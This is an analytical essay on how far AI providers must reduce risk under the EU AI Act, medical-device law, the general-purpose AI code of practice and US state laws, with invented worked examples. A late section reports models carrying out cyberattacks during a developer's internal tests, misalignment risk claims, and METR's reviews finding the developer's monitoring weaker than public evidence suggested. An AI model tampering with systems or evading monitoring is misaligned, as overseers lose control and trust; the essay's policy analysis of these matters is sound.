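This makes it harder to decide what is acceptable. The draft defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", as quoted on *AI Risk Management*, a page from the standards retailer iTeh. A company has no obvious way to measure those values. The draft includes an annex on objective evidence for the criteria, and a note recommends consultation so that providers consider different views. The draft also distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to interfere with under certain conditions. A provider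 could hardly defend any rate of violations of an absolute right as acceptable, whatever the cost of preventing them. For qualified rights, the legal conditions usually include proportionality, so proportionality also enters the analysis through them.

A provider's costs depend largely on whether the standard lets it stop reducing a risk once that risk meets the criteria. In the draft's introduction, the provider first reduces risks and then evaluates whether the residual risks are acceptable, which is the order Article 9 requires. VDE's account, published three months before the May draft, describes a hierarchy of safe design, protective measures, and information and training, but it mentions a duty to reduce risks before sale only for "unacceptable risks". If the final standard takes that approach, it will repeat the flaw that the Commission found in ISO 14971 in 2010, because a provider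 could follow it and leave feasible improvements undone. VDE also asserts that Article 9 sets no priority among measures, which is doubtful because paragraph 5 lists design first and reserves protective measures for risks "that cannot be eliminated".

The Commission has more influence over prEN 18228 than it had over ISO 14971, which an international committee wrote for a world market. According to ETUC, the committee drafting prEN 18228 finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. The draft has an annex on its relationship with the AI Act, where CEN and CENELEC could list content deviations, as CEN did for ISO 14971 in 2012. It would be better to correct the requirements themselves, since a provider may not read the annex closely.

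The enquiry ran from 7 May 2026 to the end of July, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for comment from 11 September to 11 November. No result appears to be public as of early December.

A negative vote would not necessarily prevent adoption. The companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, failed its enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. The committee revised it, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

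CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, after a positive vote on a draft, the committee may as an exceptional measure skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If the draft has the wrong stopping rule and enough national bodies approve it, the first edition could contain the error even though some of them pointed it out.

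### When the duty begins

The AI omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed Article 9 but kept the phrase "as far as technically feasible". The article applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, which is 16 months later than planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). It applies from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the Act covers through Section A of Annex I.

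iTeh lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18228. If the committee keeps to that, recruitment and credit-scoring firms will have about eight months to adapt, minus the time the Commission takes to cite the standard in the Official Journal. If it does not, they will have to decide for themselves what "technically feasible" requires, or wait for the Commission's guidelines.

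## AI-enabled medical devices under both laws

Makers of most medical devices that contain AI must reduce risks "as far as possible" under the device regulation and "as far as technically feasible" under Article 9 of the AI Act. Industry and the European Parliament wanted these duties to come through device law alone, but the AI omnibus of July 2026 kept devices under both laws. A pending reform of the device regulation may still change this. For a purely medical trade-off, such as how readily a tool that reads brain scans should raise an alarm, the two laws probably lead to the same result. They can lead to different results when the tool works less well for one ethnic group, because device law compares only medical benefits and risks.

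### When a device is a high-risk AI system

A device falls under the AI Act's high-risk rules if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a medical device itself or a safety component of one, and device law must require a notified body to assess it. The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which member states coordinate device law, applied these conditions to each class of device in guidance that it endorsed jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Board, its counterpart for the AI Act. The guidance, known as MDCG 2025-6 or AIB 2025-1 (MDCG (2025)), gives these results:

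| Type of device | High-risk AI system? |
|---|---|
| Class I, the lowest class | No, unless it is sterile, has a measuring function or is a reusable surgical instrument |
| Classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes |
| Products without a medical purpose that device law covers | Yes |
| Diagnostics, class A | Only if sterile |
| Diagnostics, classes B, C and D | Yes |
| Devices that a hospital makes for its own use | No |

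Software that interprets scans almost always needs assessment by a notified body, so its maker must comply with both laws. A hospital that trains the same software for its own patients does not have to comply with Article 9 of the AI Act, even though the patients face the same risk. It must still meet the relevant safety requirements of the device regulation.

The omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency to a device no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger someone. The high-risk rules therefore cover an AI feature that controls a scanner's radiation dose, but not one that sorts its old images by date. The change doesn't help makers of diagnostic software, because their software is itself the device.

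### The dispute over the overlap

Within a month, the Commission made two proposals that differed on how the AI Act should apply to medical devices. Its omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 would postpone the high-risk rules but still apply them directly to devices. On 16 December it proposed reforming the device regulations in COM(2025) 1023. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this reform would make device law the primary framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. Makers would no longer follow Article 9 directly, and notified bodies would check AI-specific requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment.

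In March 2026 Parliament tried to make this change sooner by voting to use the omnibus to move product laws, including those on medical devices, from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly (IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*). MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, defended the vote in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. It argued that Parliament had kept every safeguard, including human oversight and data governance, and had only moved the checks to notified bodies that already specialise in devices.

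The campaign group Health Action International disagreed, objecting in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would make those requirements depend on later delegated acts and standards, with no guarantee of when these would arrive or what they would cover. This objection is serious, but legislators can meet much of it by setting a deadline and requiring protection consistent with the AI Act, as they did for machinery.

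Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 that moved machinery out of Section A but left medical devices in it. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe attributed the exemption for industrial AI to sustained German pressure and said the Council's position had prevailed on devices. If that is right, bargaining does more than any difference in risk to explain why a warehouse robot falls under one formula and a surgical robot under two.

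The device reform has reopened a question that Taylor Wessing called "settled" after the deal. MedTech Europe immediately described the reform as the "critical vehicle" for its demands. In September, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned that the reform could also take devices out of the AI Act. TÜV-Verband represents German testing organisations, some of which work as notified bodies and have a commercial interest in more testing.

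Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. The committee's text largely retains the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and TÜV-Verband criticised exemptions from the AI Act the same day. The committee therefore seems to have kept, at least in part, the plan to take devices out of the Act's direct reach. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, but Article 9 does not bind device makers until 2 August 2028, so the change could take effect before the article applies to any device.

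### Relief from duplicated requirements

For now, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives device makers relief. It requires the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on fitting the AI Act's risk and quality management into existing systems. The Commission must also request standards that help makers comply with both laws at once. Notified bodies for devices can assess AI requirements if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for a separate designation within 18 months of the omnibus's entry into force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates that to 27 July 2026, so the deadline falls in late January 2028.

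The Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements, including those in Article 9, where a product law protects people at least as well. There is a good case that device law meets this test for health and safety, because it imposes a strict duty to reduce risk. But the general requirements in Annex I to the device regulation contain no comparable duty to reduce risks to fundamental rights. The Commission could therefore probably relieve device makers of only part of Article 9.

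Many existing products will stay outside Article 9 for longer. If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the high-risk rules apply, it can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. A maker of diagnostic software may therefore hesitate to redesign a product, even to make it safer. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include tools sold to some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

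### Combining the two risk management systems

The joint guidance lets a manufacturer run one risk management system for both laws. The manufacturer can add the requirements of Article 9 of the AI Act to the procedures and documents it already has under device law, and it needs only one set of technical documentation. This reduces only the paperwork, since the device must still comply fully with each law. The guidance is not binding and does not represent the Commission's official position.

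MDCG offers little help on how far the maker must reduce risk. In its answer on risk management, it says both laws require makers to reduce the risks they have identified and to address those that "can reasonably be mitigated". That limit comes from Article 9(3) of the AI Act. The duty to reduce risk in Annex I to the device regulation has no such limit, so a maker would be unwise to rely on MDCG's wording with a notified body. MDCG does not mention technical feasibility or the benefit-risk qualifier in the answer, or explain what to do if they conflict.

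Elsewhere MDCG does the reverse and applies device law to human oversight, which the AI Act requires. It treats oversight as a risk control measure and follows device law's order of priority, which starts with reducing risks "as far as possible" through safe design. It also sensibly warns that software in highly autonomous surgical devices should not let a surgeon intervene at a critical moment if the interruption would endanger the patient. More oversight can thus make a device less safe, and the benefit-risk qualifier addresses this kind of problem.

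In 2023, the American and British standards bodies AAMI and BSI published BS/AAMI 34971, a joint guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps the steps of ISO 14971 and lists what makers should look for at each one, including biased or unrepresentative data, doctors who trust the software too much, and systems that change as they learn. The international committee behind ISO 14971 has taken up the subject in ISO/TS 24971-2, a second part of its own guidance.

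Such guides are more useful for finding risks than for deciding when to stop reducing them, because ISO 14971 leaves that decision to each maker's policy. The 2023 guide also predates the final wording of Article 9 of the AI Act. A maker that follows the guide may find that its software performs badly for some patients but still not know how much improvement the law requires.

### Setting the alarm threshold on a stroke tool

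Suppose a company sells software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke and moves suspicious ones to the front of the doctor's queue. Over its lifetime it checks 100,000 scans, of which 5,000 show a stroke. If the company lowers the score at which the software raises an alarm, the software misses fewer strokes but sends doctors more false alarms.

All the figures are invented. One in five patients whose stroke the tool misses suffers lasting disability because treatment comes late. One in 1,000 false alarms causes equally serious harm to another patient, who has to wait while a doctor examines a scan that shows no stroke.

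| Sensitivity | Strokes missed | False alarms | Patients harmed by missed strokes | Patients harmed by false alarms | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 2,000 | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| Medium | 250 | 6,000 | 50 | 6 | 56 |
| High | 150 | 20,000 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Very high | 100 | 60,000 | 20 | 60 | 80 |

Under device law, the maker must go up to the high setting, because each step from low to medium to high reduces the risk of missed strokes and leaves patients better off overall. The very high setting would spare ten more patients the effects of a missed stroke but harm 40 more through false alarms. That would worsen the benefit-risk balance, so under the qualifier the maker does not have to go that far.

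The result depends on how hospitals handle the false alarms. If they hire enough doctors that nobody waits, false alarms harm no one, and the very high setting becomes best, with 20 patients harmed instead of 30. At five minutes each, the extra 40,000 false alarms would take about 3,300 hours of doctors' time. Device law takes into account the harm to patients kept waiting by this extra work, but not the cost of the doctors' time. The maker therefore needs either to know how its customers staff their emergency departments or to let each hospital choose from settings the maker has tested.

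Article 9 has no benefit-risk qualifier, so a literal reading causes the same problem here as with the welfare office's fraud detector. Applied to missed strokes alone, Article 9 would require the maker to keep raising the sensitivity until the tool flagged all 100,000 scans. The tool would then miss no strokes, but every patient would wait in the ordinary queue. If the delay harmed one in five of the 5,000 stroke patients, that would be 1,000 people, the same number as with no tool.

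False alarms are also a risk to health, and Article 9 requires the maker to reduce that risk. The maker cannot minimise both risks, so it has to rely on the acceptability test for the overall residual risk. It can reasonably judge the very high setting unacceptable, because that setting harms 30 more patients than one that costs no more.

This route is less secure than the one in device law. Having no tool harms 1,000 patients, so even 80 looks acceptable by comparison. A maker that judged acceptability this way could not use the test to reject the very high setting, and the duty to reduce missed strokes, read literally, would still push it toward that setting. To reject it, the maker has to compare the settings with each other as well as with having no tool. A court would probably accept that comparison, but Article 9 does not explicitly mention it.

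### Worse accuracy for one ethnic group

Now suppose that 500 of the 5,000 stroke patients belong to an ethnic group with few scans in the training data. At the high setting, the tool misses 60 of their strokes, or 12%, but only 90 of the other 4,500, or 2%. The engineers consider three changes, none of which affects the number of false alarms:

| Version of the tool | Strokes missed in the group | Strokes missed among others | Total missed |
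|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60 (12%) | 90 (2%) | 150 |
| Train on new scans from the group, for €8 million | 20 (4%) | 90 (2%) | 110 |
| Give the group's existing scans more weight in training | 30 (6%) | 130 (2.9%) | 160 |
| Lower accuracy for everybody else | 60 (12%) | 540 (12%) | 600 |

Read strictly, both laws require the new scans, which would prevent 40 missed strokes, and so eight cases of disability, without making anyone worse off. The maker could not refuse because of the cost, which is €1 million per case of disability prevented. Under ALARP, the maker could refuse if only health benefits counted, each case were valued at €200,000 and the disproportion factor were 3, because the limit would then be €600,000 per case.

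The laws diverge if the maker cannot obtain new scans. Giving more weight to the existing ones would halve the group's missed strokes but cause ten more missed strokes overall, leading to two more cases of disability. Under device law, the qualifier probably excuses the maker from making this change, because patients as a whole would be worse off. Under Article 9, the unequal accuracy is also a risk to the right not to suffer discrimination, and the change is technically feasible. The maker cannot dismiss that risk just because other patients gain more than this group loses. It also cannot rely on the group being better off with the tool than without it, since that benefit does not justify giving the group worse protection than everyone else.

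The acceptability test has to settle this conflict too, but it provides no way to weigh a missed stroke against unequal treatment. EU law on indirect discrimination suggests an approach. It accepts a rule or practice that puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Detecting as many strokes as possible is a legitimate aim, but a maker that could have bought the new scans would struggle to show that the current tool was necessary. A maker that could not get them would have a reasonable case for keeping the current tool, provided it told hospitals about the weakness so that doctors did not take the lack of an alarm to rule out a stroke in these patients.

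Equality can't be the only test either, as the last version in the table shows. That version eliminates the difference in accuracy but misses 450 more strokes and helps nobody. Article 9 protects health as well as fundamental rights, so the maker can reject this version as an unacceptable risk to health.

To find the problem, the maker must know which patients belong to the group. The omnibus allows providers of high-risk systems to process data on ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must delete the ethnicity data once they have corrected the bias. Article 9 also requires testing against metrics set in advance. The maker could set a maximum rate of missed strokes for each group as well as overall.

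Under device law, MDCG expects clinical data to represent the intended patients and to reveal subgroups for which the software underperforms. But if the device reform ends the direct application of Article 9 of the AI Act, a manufacturer that finds such a subgroup may be able to rely on the benefit-risk qualifier and leave the difference in performance uncorrected. That will depend on how fully the Commission carries the Act's protection of fundamental rights over into device law.

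## What current rules ask of frontier AI developers

No law written for developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, uses any of the formulas compared so far. The AI Act requires these developers to "mitigate" systemic risks but does not specify how far. The EU's voluntary code of practice lets them stop once a risk is acceptable under criteria they write themselves. California requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will do much the same from January 2027. Developers therefore largely decide for themselves when they have reduced a risk enough. Independent reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report suggest that outsiders will struggle to check whether a developer has met its own standard.

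### The duty in Article 55

Article 9 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models as such. If OpenAI sold a tool for ranking job applicants, it would have to reduce that tool's risks as far as technically feasible, but the model behind the tool would fall under a separate chapter of the Act.

The strictest duties in that chapter apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

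Article 55(1)(b), as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that they should do so continuously, for example through risk management policies. Neither passage specifies how far providers must try to reduce these risks, so on a literal reading, a developer that cut the risk of a biological attack by 1% would have mitigated it.

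Legislators can hardly have meant that, but the rest of the article does little to clarify what they did mean. It requires model evaluations "reflecting the state of the art" and an adequate level of cybersecurity, but sets no level for mitigation. A court could not easily apply the phrase "technically feasible" from Article 9, because legislators left it out here. It would probably rely on the purpose of the duty and on proportionality, and require more effort against graver risks.

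The article has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaching it since August 2026. No court appears to have interpreted it yet. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found it unclear what assessing and mitigating risk meant in practice, and looked to the code of practice for the answer.

### Acceptable risk in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a Safety and Security chapter for providers covered by Article 55 of the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code's objectives state that even adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

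Under Measure 4.1, a developer divides each systemic risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and depend at least partly on what the model can do, and the current model must not yet have reached at least one of them. For biological weapons, for instance, one tier might be a model that explains textbook biology, and the next a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The code sets no limit on acceptable risk, so the developer describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable and justifies that choice.

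The developer must also leave a safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model will become more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, and that users will get around the safeguards. The code gives no figure for the margin either.

Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise it must restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The same steps apply if the developer can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon stop being acceptable. The measure covers development and internal use as well as sale, which makes it wider than most product law.

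An invented example shows what the rule does and doesn't require. A developer decides to accept a yearly chance of up to 1 in 10,000 that its model helps cause a biological attack. It estimates the chance at 1 in 50,000, so the model would pass without a safety margin. With a tenfold margin, the developer must treat the estimate as 1 in 5,000, and the model fails. The developer then adds a filter that cuts the estimated risk to a quarter, or 1 in 200,000. With the margin, that counts as 1 in 20,000, so the developer may proceed.

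Suppose a second filter would halve the remaining risk for €50,000 a year. If an attack would cause €10 billion of harm, the filter is worth €25,000 a year. ALARP with a disproportion factor of 3 requires the filter, because the spending limit is then €75,000 a year. A strict reading of "technically feasible" requires it at almost any price. The code does not require it, because the risk is already acceptable.

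A recital in the code counts against this reading. It states that appropriate measures will "often" mean adopting at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. But the glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", and under Commitment 5 the purpose of safety mitigations is to make risks acceptable. Once the first filter has made the risk acceptable, the second is hard to call necessary. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes mitigation as reducing risk "until acceptability is reached", and Ziosi was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the chapter.

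The Commission objected to this kind of threshold in the 2007 device standard, but has published a code that uses one for models that might contribute to a catastrophe. Unlike device law, however, Article 55 of the AI Act does not require developers to reduce risks as far as possible. The code also makes the threshold easier for a regulator to see, because the developer must give the Commission's AI Office its full framework and a report that justifies the decision to proceed, including the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would fail. But the developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

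"State of the art" has a stricter meaning in the code than in device law. In the code's glossary, "best practice" means generally accepted practice, and the state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A developer therefore can't defend weak tests by showing that its rivals' are equally weak. The code applies this standard most clearly to evaluation, risk modelling and risk estimation. Its standard for safeguards is that they be appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure".

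Proportionality limits the duty less than one might expect. The code requires assessment and mitigation to be proportionate to the risks, but it applies this to the degree of scrutiny, especially the detail in documents and reports. The code allows for cost mainly through simpler procedures for small companies and a recital that welcomes more efficient methods if they achieve equal or better safety. A developer can thus choose the cheaper of two equally good filters, but the code gives it no express right to proceed with an unacceptable risk because a filter is expensive. However, a developer that sets its own criteria can let cost influence which risks it deems acceptable.

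### California and New York

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework describing how they identify catastrophic risks, set thresholds and apply mitigations. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The law doesn't set a level to which developers must reduce these risks, so a developer could comply by adopting ALARP or by promising only to be no worse than its competitors.

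The main constraint is that a developer must follow its published framework or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives a voluntary stopping rule legal force, but only until the developer changes it, which it can do at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act came close to setting a standard of effort. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". American courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. Under that test, the prohibition would have been a cost-balanced duty with a disproportion factor of 1, which is weaker than ALARP but stronger than anything in California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed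 the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amended act drops the prohibition and largely follows SB 53, but requires faster incident reporting.

Congress could still override both laws. A draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic in October would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

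One older law may already impose ALARP on some frontier developers. Section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act requires employers to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their business does not expose people outside their workforce to health or safety risks. Its wording could cover a laboratory in London whose model helped somebody make a weapon. No regulator seems to have tried to apply it this way, and a court might well find the link between the laboratory and any resulting injury too remote.

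### The developers' own stopping rules

Because these laws let developers decide how much risk is acceptable, the companies' own frameworks matter more than such documents usually would. Some set a fixed threshold, requiring certain safeguards for any model with particular dangerous abilities. Others are based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If anyone can download a rival's model that gives good instructions for making a toxin, a new model with the same ability may add very little risk, even though the total risk is high.

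In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the code's rule on proceeding with the companies' frameworks. The table includes the versions of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks that the institute used, and Anthropic's framework before and after a rewrite in February 2026.

| Framework | When the developer may proceed | Role of other developers | Type |
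|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | When safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm from a model that has reached a capability threshold | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Fixed threshold with a marginal-risk exception |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | When an internal body accepts the safety case for a model that has reached a critical capability level | Precautions achieve less if other developers do not match them | Fixed threshold, then a judgement of acceptability |
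| Anthropic, May 2025 | When safety and security measures keep catastrophic risks "below acceptable levels" | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed the threshold without them | Fixed threshold with a marginal-risk exception |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | When the company judges the risk justified, with its reasoning in a public risk report | Some commitments depend on what competitors do | Mainly marginal risk, with a weighing of benefits |

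None of these rules requires developers to reduce risk regardless of cost, because each lets them stop while a cheap improvement is still available. They also aren't ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) duties, because none requires developers to add safeguards until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

Before using its exception to relax a requirement, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the decision, and conclude that relaxing the requirement would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

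Anthropic has moved furthest from a fixed limit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate measures. The version that Anthropic (2026) introduced the following February made this commitment depend partly on the company's lead over its competitors. Anthropic would delay a dangerous model if that lead was significant, but not necessarily if others were close behind. The current edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

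Anthropic also counts its own presence at the frontier as a benefit. Its August report has a section on the benefits of operating there, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, argues that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This argument resembles the benefit-risk qualifier in device law, but its idea of benefit is much looser. A device maker must show that its product helps patients, and can't count the good it might do by staying ahead of less careful manufacturers.

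A developer can change even a fixed threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Both changes may be justified, since developers are still learning what to measure. But a company that revises a threshold as its models approach it has a conflict of interest.

### METR's attempts to check Anthropic's judgement

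Anthropic's August report is a useful test of whether outsiders can verify such a judgement. The report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In it, the company raised its rating for the risk that models tamper with the systems they work in from "very low" to "low", after three models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Staff were still heavily using an unreleased model more capable than any the company sold.

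The report's case on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) has eight main claims, many with probabilities given in words. For example, it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive, and catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 60%, which leaves a 0.4% chance of such misalignment that the safeguards do not contain. Another might take them to mean 5% and 55%, which leaves 2.25%, more than five times as much. Other claims, such as those about the limits on what models can do covertly, would lower both figures, but "low" is still too vague for an outsider to compare with a threshold.

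METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The rating may therefore be right for a reason that weakens as models become more capable.

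Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Giving evaluators more access did not settle the disagreements. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated R&D. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated AI research, which SiliconANGLE quotes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". In its August report, Anthropic judged that it was below this threshold. METR's evaluators saw extensive private data before publishing their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"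 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. They agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models.

The public can't easily judge who was right in August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant.

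## Cost-blind and cost-balanced duties applied to catastrophic AI risk

The competing formulas require anything from one safeguard to four when applied to the same hypothetical AI model. The gap narrows as the possible harm grows, because even an equal weighing of cost and risk calls for very expensive safeguards when millions of lives are at stake. A developer can escape a cost-balanced duty more easily than a cost-blind one by underestimating the risk, but the cost-balanced duty also defines when the developer may stop and requires it to give its reasons. Every formula governs only how hard a developer must try. Even great effort can leave an intolerable danger, so each formula needs a separate limit on residual risk.

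### Four safeguards for one model

All the figures here are made up. A company sells a model that many biologists use. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe, such as the release of an engineered virus, that does $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is therefore $100 million a year. The company can take four measures, each on top of the ones before:

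| Measure | Yearly cost | Effect on the remaining chance | Expected harm prevented per year | Chance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Filter on dangerous requests | $10 million | Halves it | $50 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| B. Monitoring of users | $100 million | Halves it | $25 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| C. Second, separately built monitoring system | $500 million | Removes a fifth | $5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
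| D. Refusal of all biology questions | $20 billion of lost research | Halves it | $10 million | 1 in 10,000 |

If cost and risk count equally, the company must take a measure only when it prevents more harm than it costs, so it needs only filter A. Under ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10, the spending limit for B is $250 million, so the company must pay for it. The limit for C is $50 million, so the company may leave it out.

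When the device formula is applied to AI, the benefit is the research instead of medical treatment. Measure C costs only money, so the company must take it. Under the benefit-risk qualifier, the company need not take D, which would destroy $20 billion of benefit to remove $10 million of expected harm. "As far as technically feasible", read literally, requires D too, because any company can make its model refuse biology questions. It would also require the model to refuse chemistry questions, and eventually all questions, because those refusals are feasible too.

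| Formula | Measures required | Chance of catastrophe left |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weighing | A | 1 in 2,000 |
| ALARP with a factor of 10 | A, B | 1 in 4,000 |
| Device formula | A, B, C | 1 in 5,000 |
| Technical feasibility, read literally | A, B, C, D | 1 in 10,000 |

If a ceiling also barred companies from running any model with a yearly chance of catastrophe above 1 in 10,000, only all four measures together would meet it. Without C, the least effective measure, the chance would be 1 in 8,000. Under any of the formulas, the company would have to give up biology, find a better safeguard or withdraw the model.

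### When the harm is a hundred times greater

*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop a particle collider that some feared would destroy the Earth, values a life at $5 million, a standard figure in economics. At that value, $100 billion of harm is equivalent to 20,000 deaths. A virus that killed 2 million people would do $10 trillion of harm, a hundred times as much.

At $10 trillion, the same four measures prevent a hundred times more expected harm for the same cost. Filter A prevents $5 billion a year, B $2.5 billion, C $500 million and D $1 billion. C's cost now equals its benefit, so equal weighing just about requires it. ALARP, with a spending limit of $5 billion, easily requires it, and so does the device formula. All three still excuse D, because $20 billion of lost research exceeds even the ALARP limit of $10 billion, and only the literal reading of technical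 feasibility requires it.

If the biology research were worth $5 billion instead of $20 billion, ALARP would be stricter than the device formula. The device formula would not require D, because the lost benefit would be five times the harm prevented. ALARP would require it, because five is below the factor of 10. A duty that weighs cost can therefore demand more than one that ignores cost when the measure reduces usefulness.

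For human extinction, every formula would require all four measures. Eight billion lives at $5 million each come to $40 quadrillion, so D would prevent $4 trillion of expected harm a year. That result depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. *The Black Hole Case* criticises Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, for adjusting that value according to how small the risk is. With the standard $5 million restored, the analysis looks "extremely unfavorable" for particle accelerators.

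Economists have reached similarly demanding results for AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the slang term for the probability that AI destroys humanity, models a planner who wants the best for everyone. In the baseline case, advanced AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, but the planner should develop it only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. If nobody could stop development, the planner would give up at least 10% of all consumption every year to remove the risk, even on the low estimates of that risk that the paper attributes to Yann LeCun, an AI researcher sceptical of such fears. These figures depend on assumptions about risk aversion and a 3% discount rate, but they show that a test that weighs cost can still be strict.

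The choice of formula therefore matters most for catastrophes of limited scale. As the harm approaches extinction, the result depends much more on the probability and on how a regulator values the loss.

### The case for ignoring cost

In practice, a developer has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and a low estimate saves it money. Under ALARP with a factor of 10 and $100 billion of harm, the company can drop monitoring B if it estimates the initial chance at less than 1 in 2,500 instead of 1 in 1,000. It can also drop filter A if its estimate is less than 1 in 50,000. The device formula requires A, B and C at any of these estimates, because they all reduce the risk without reducing the model's benefits.

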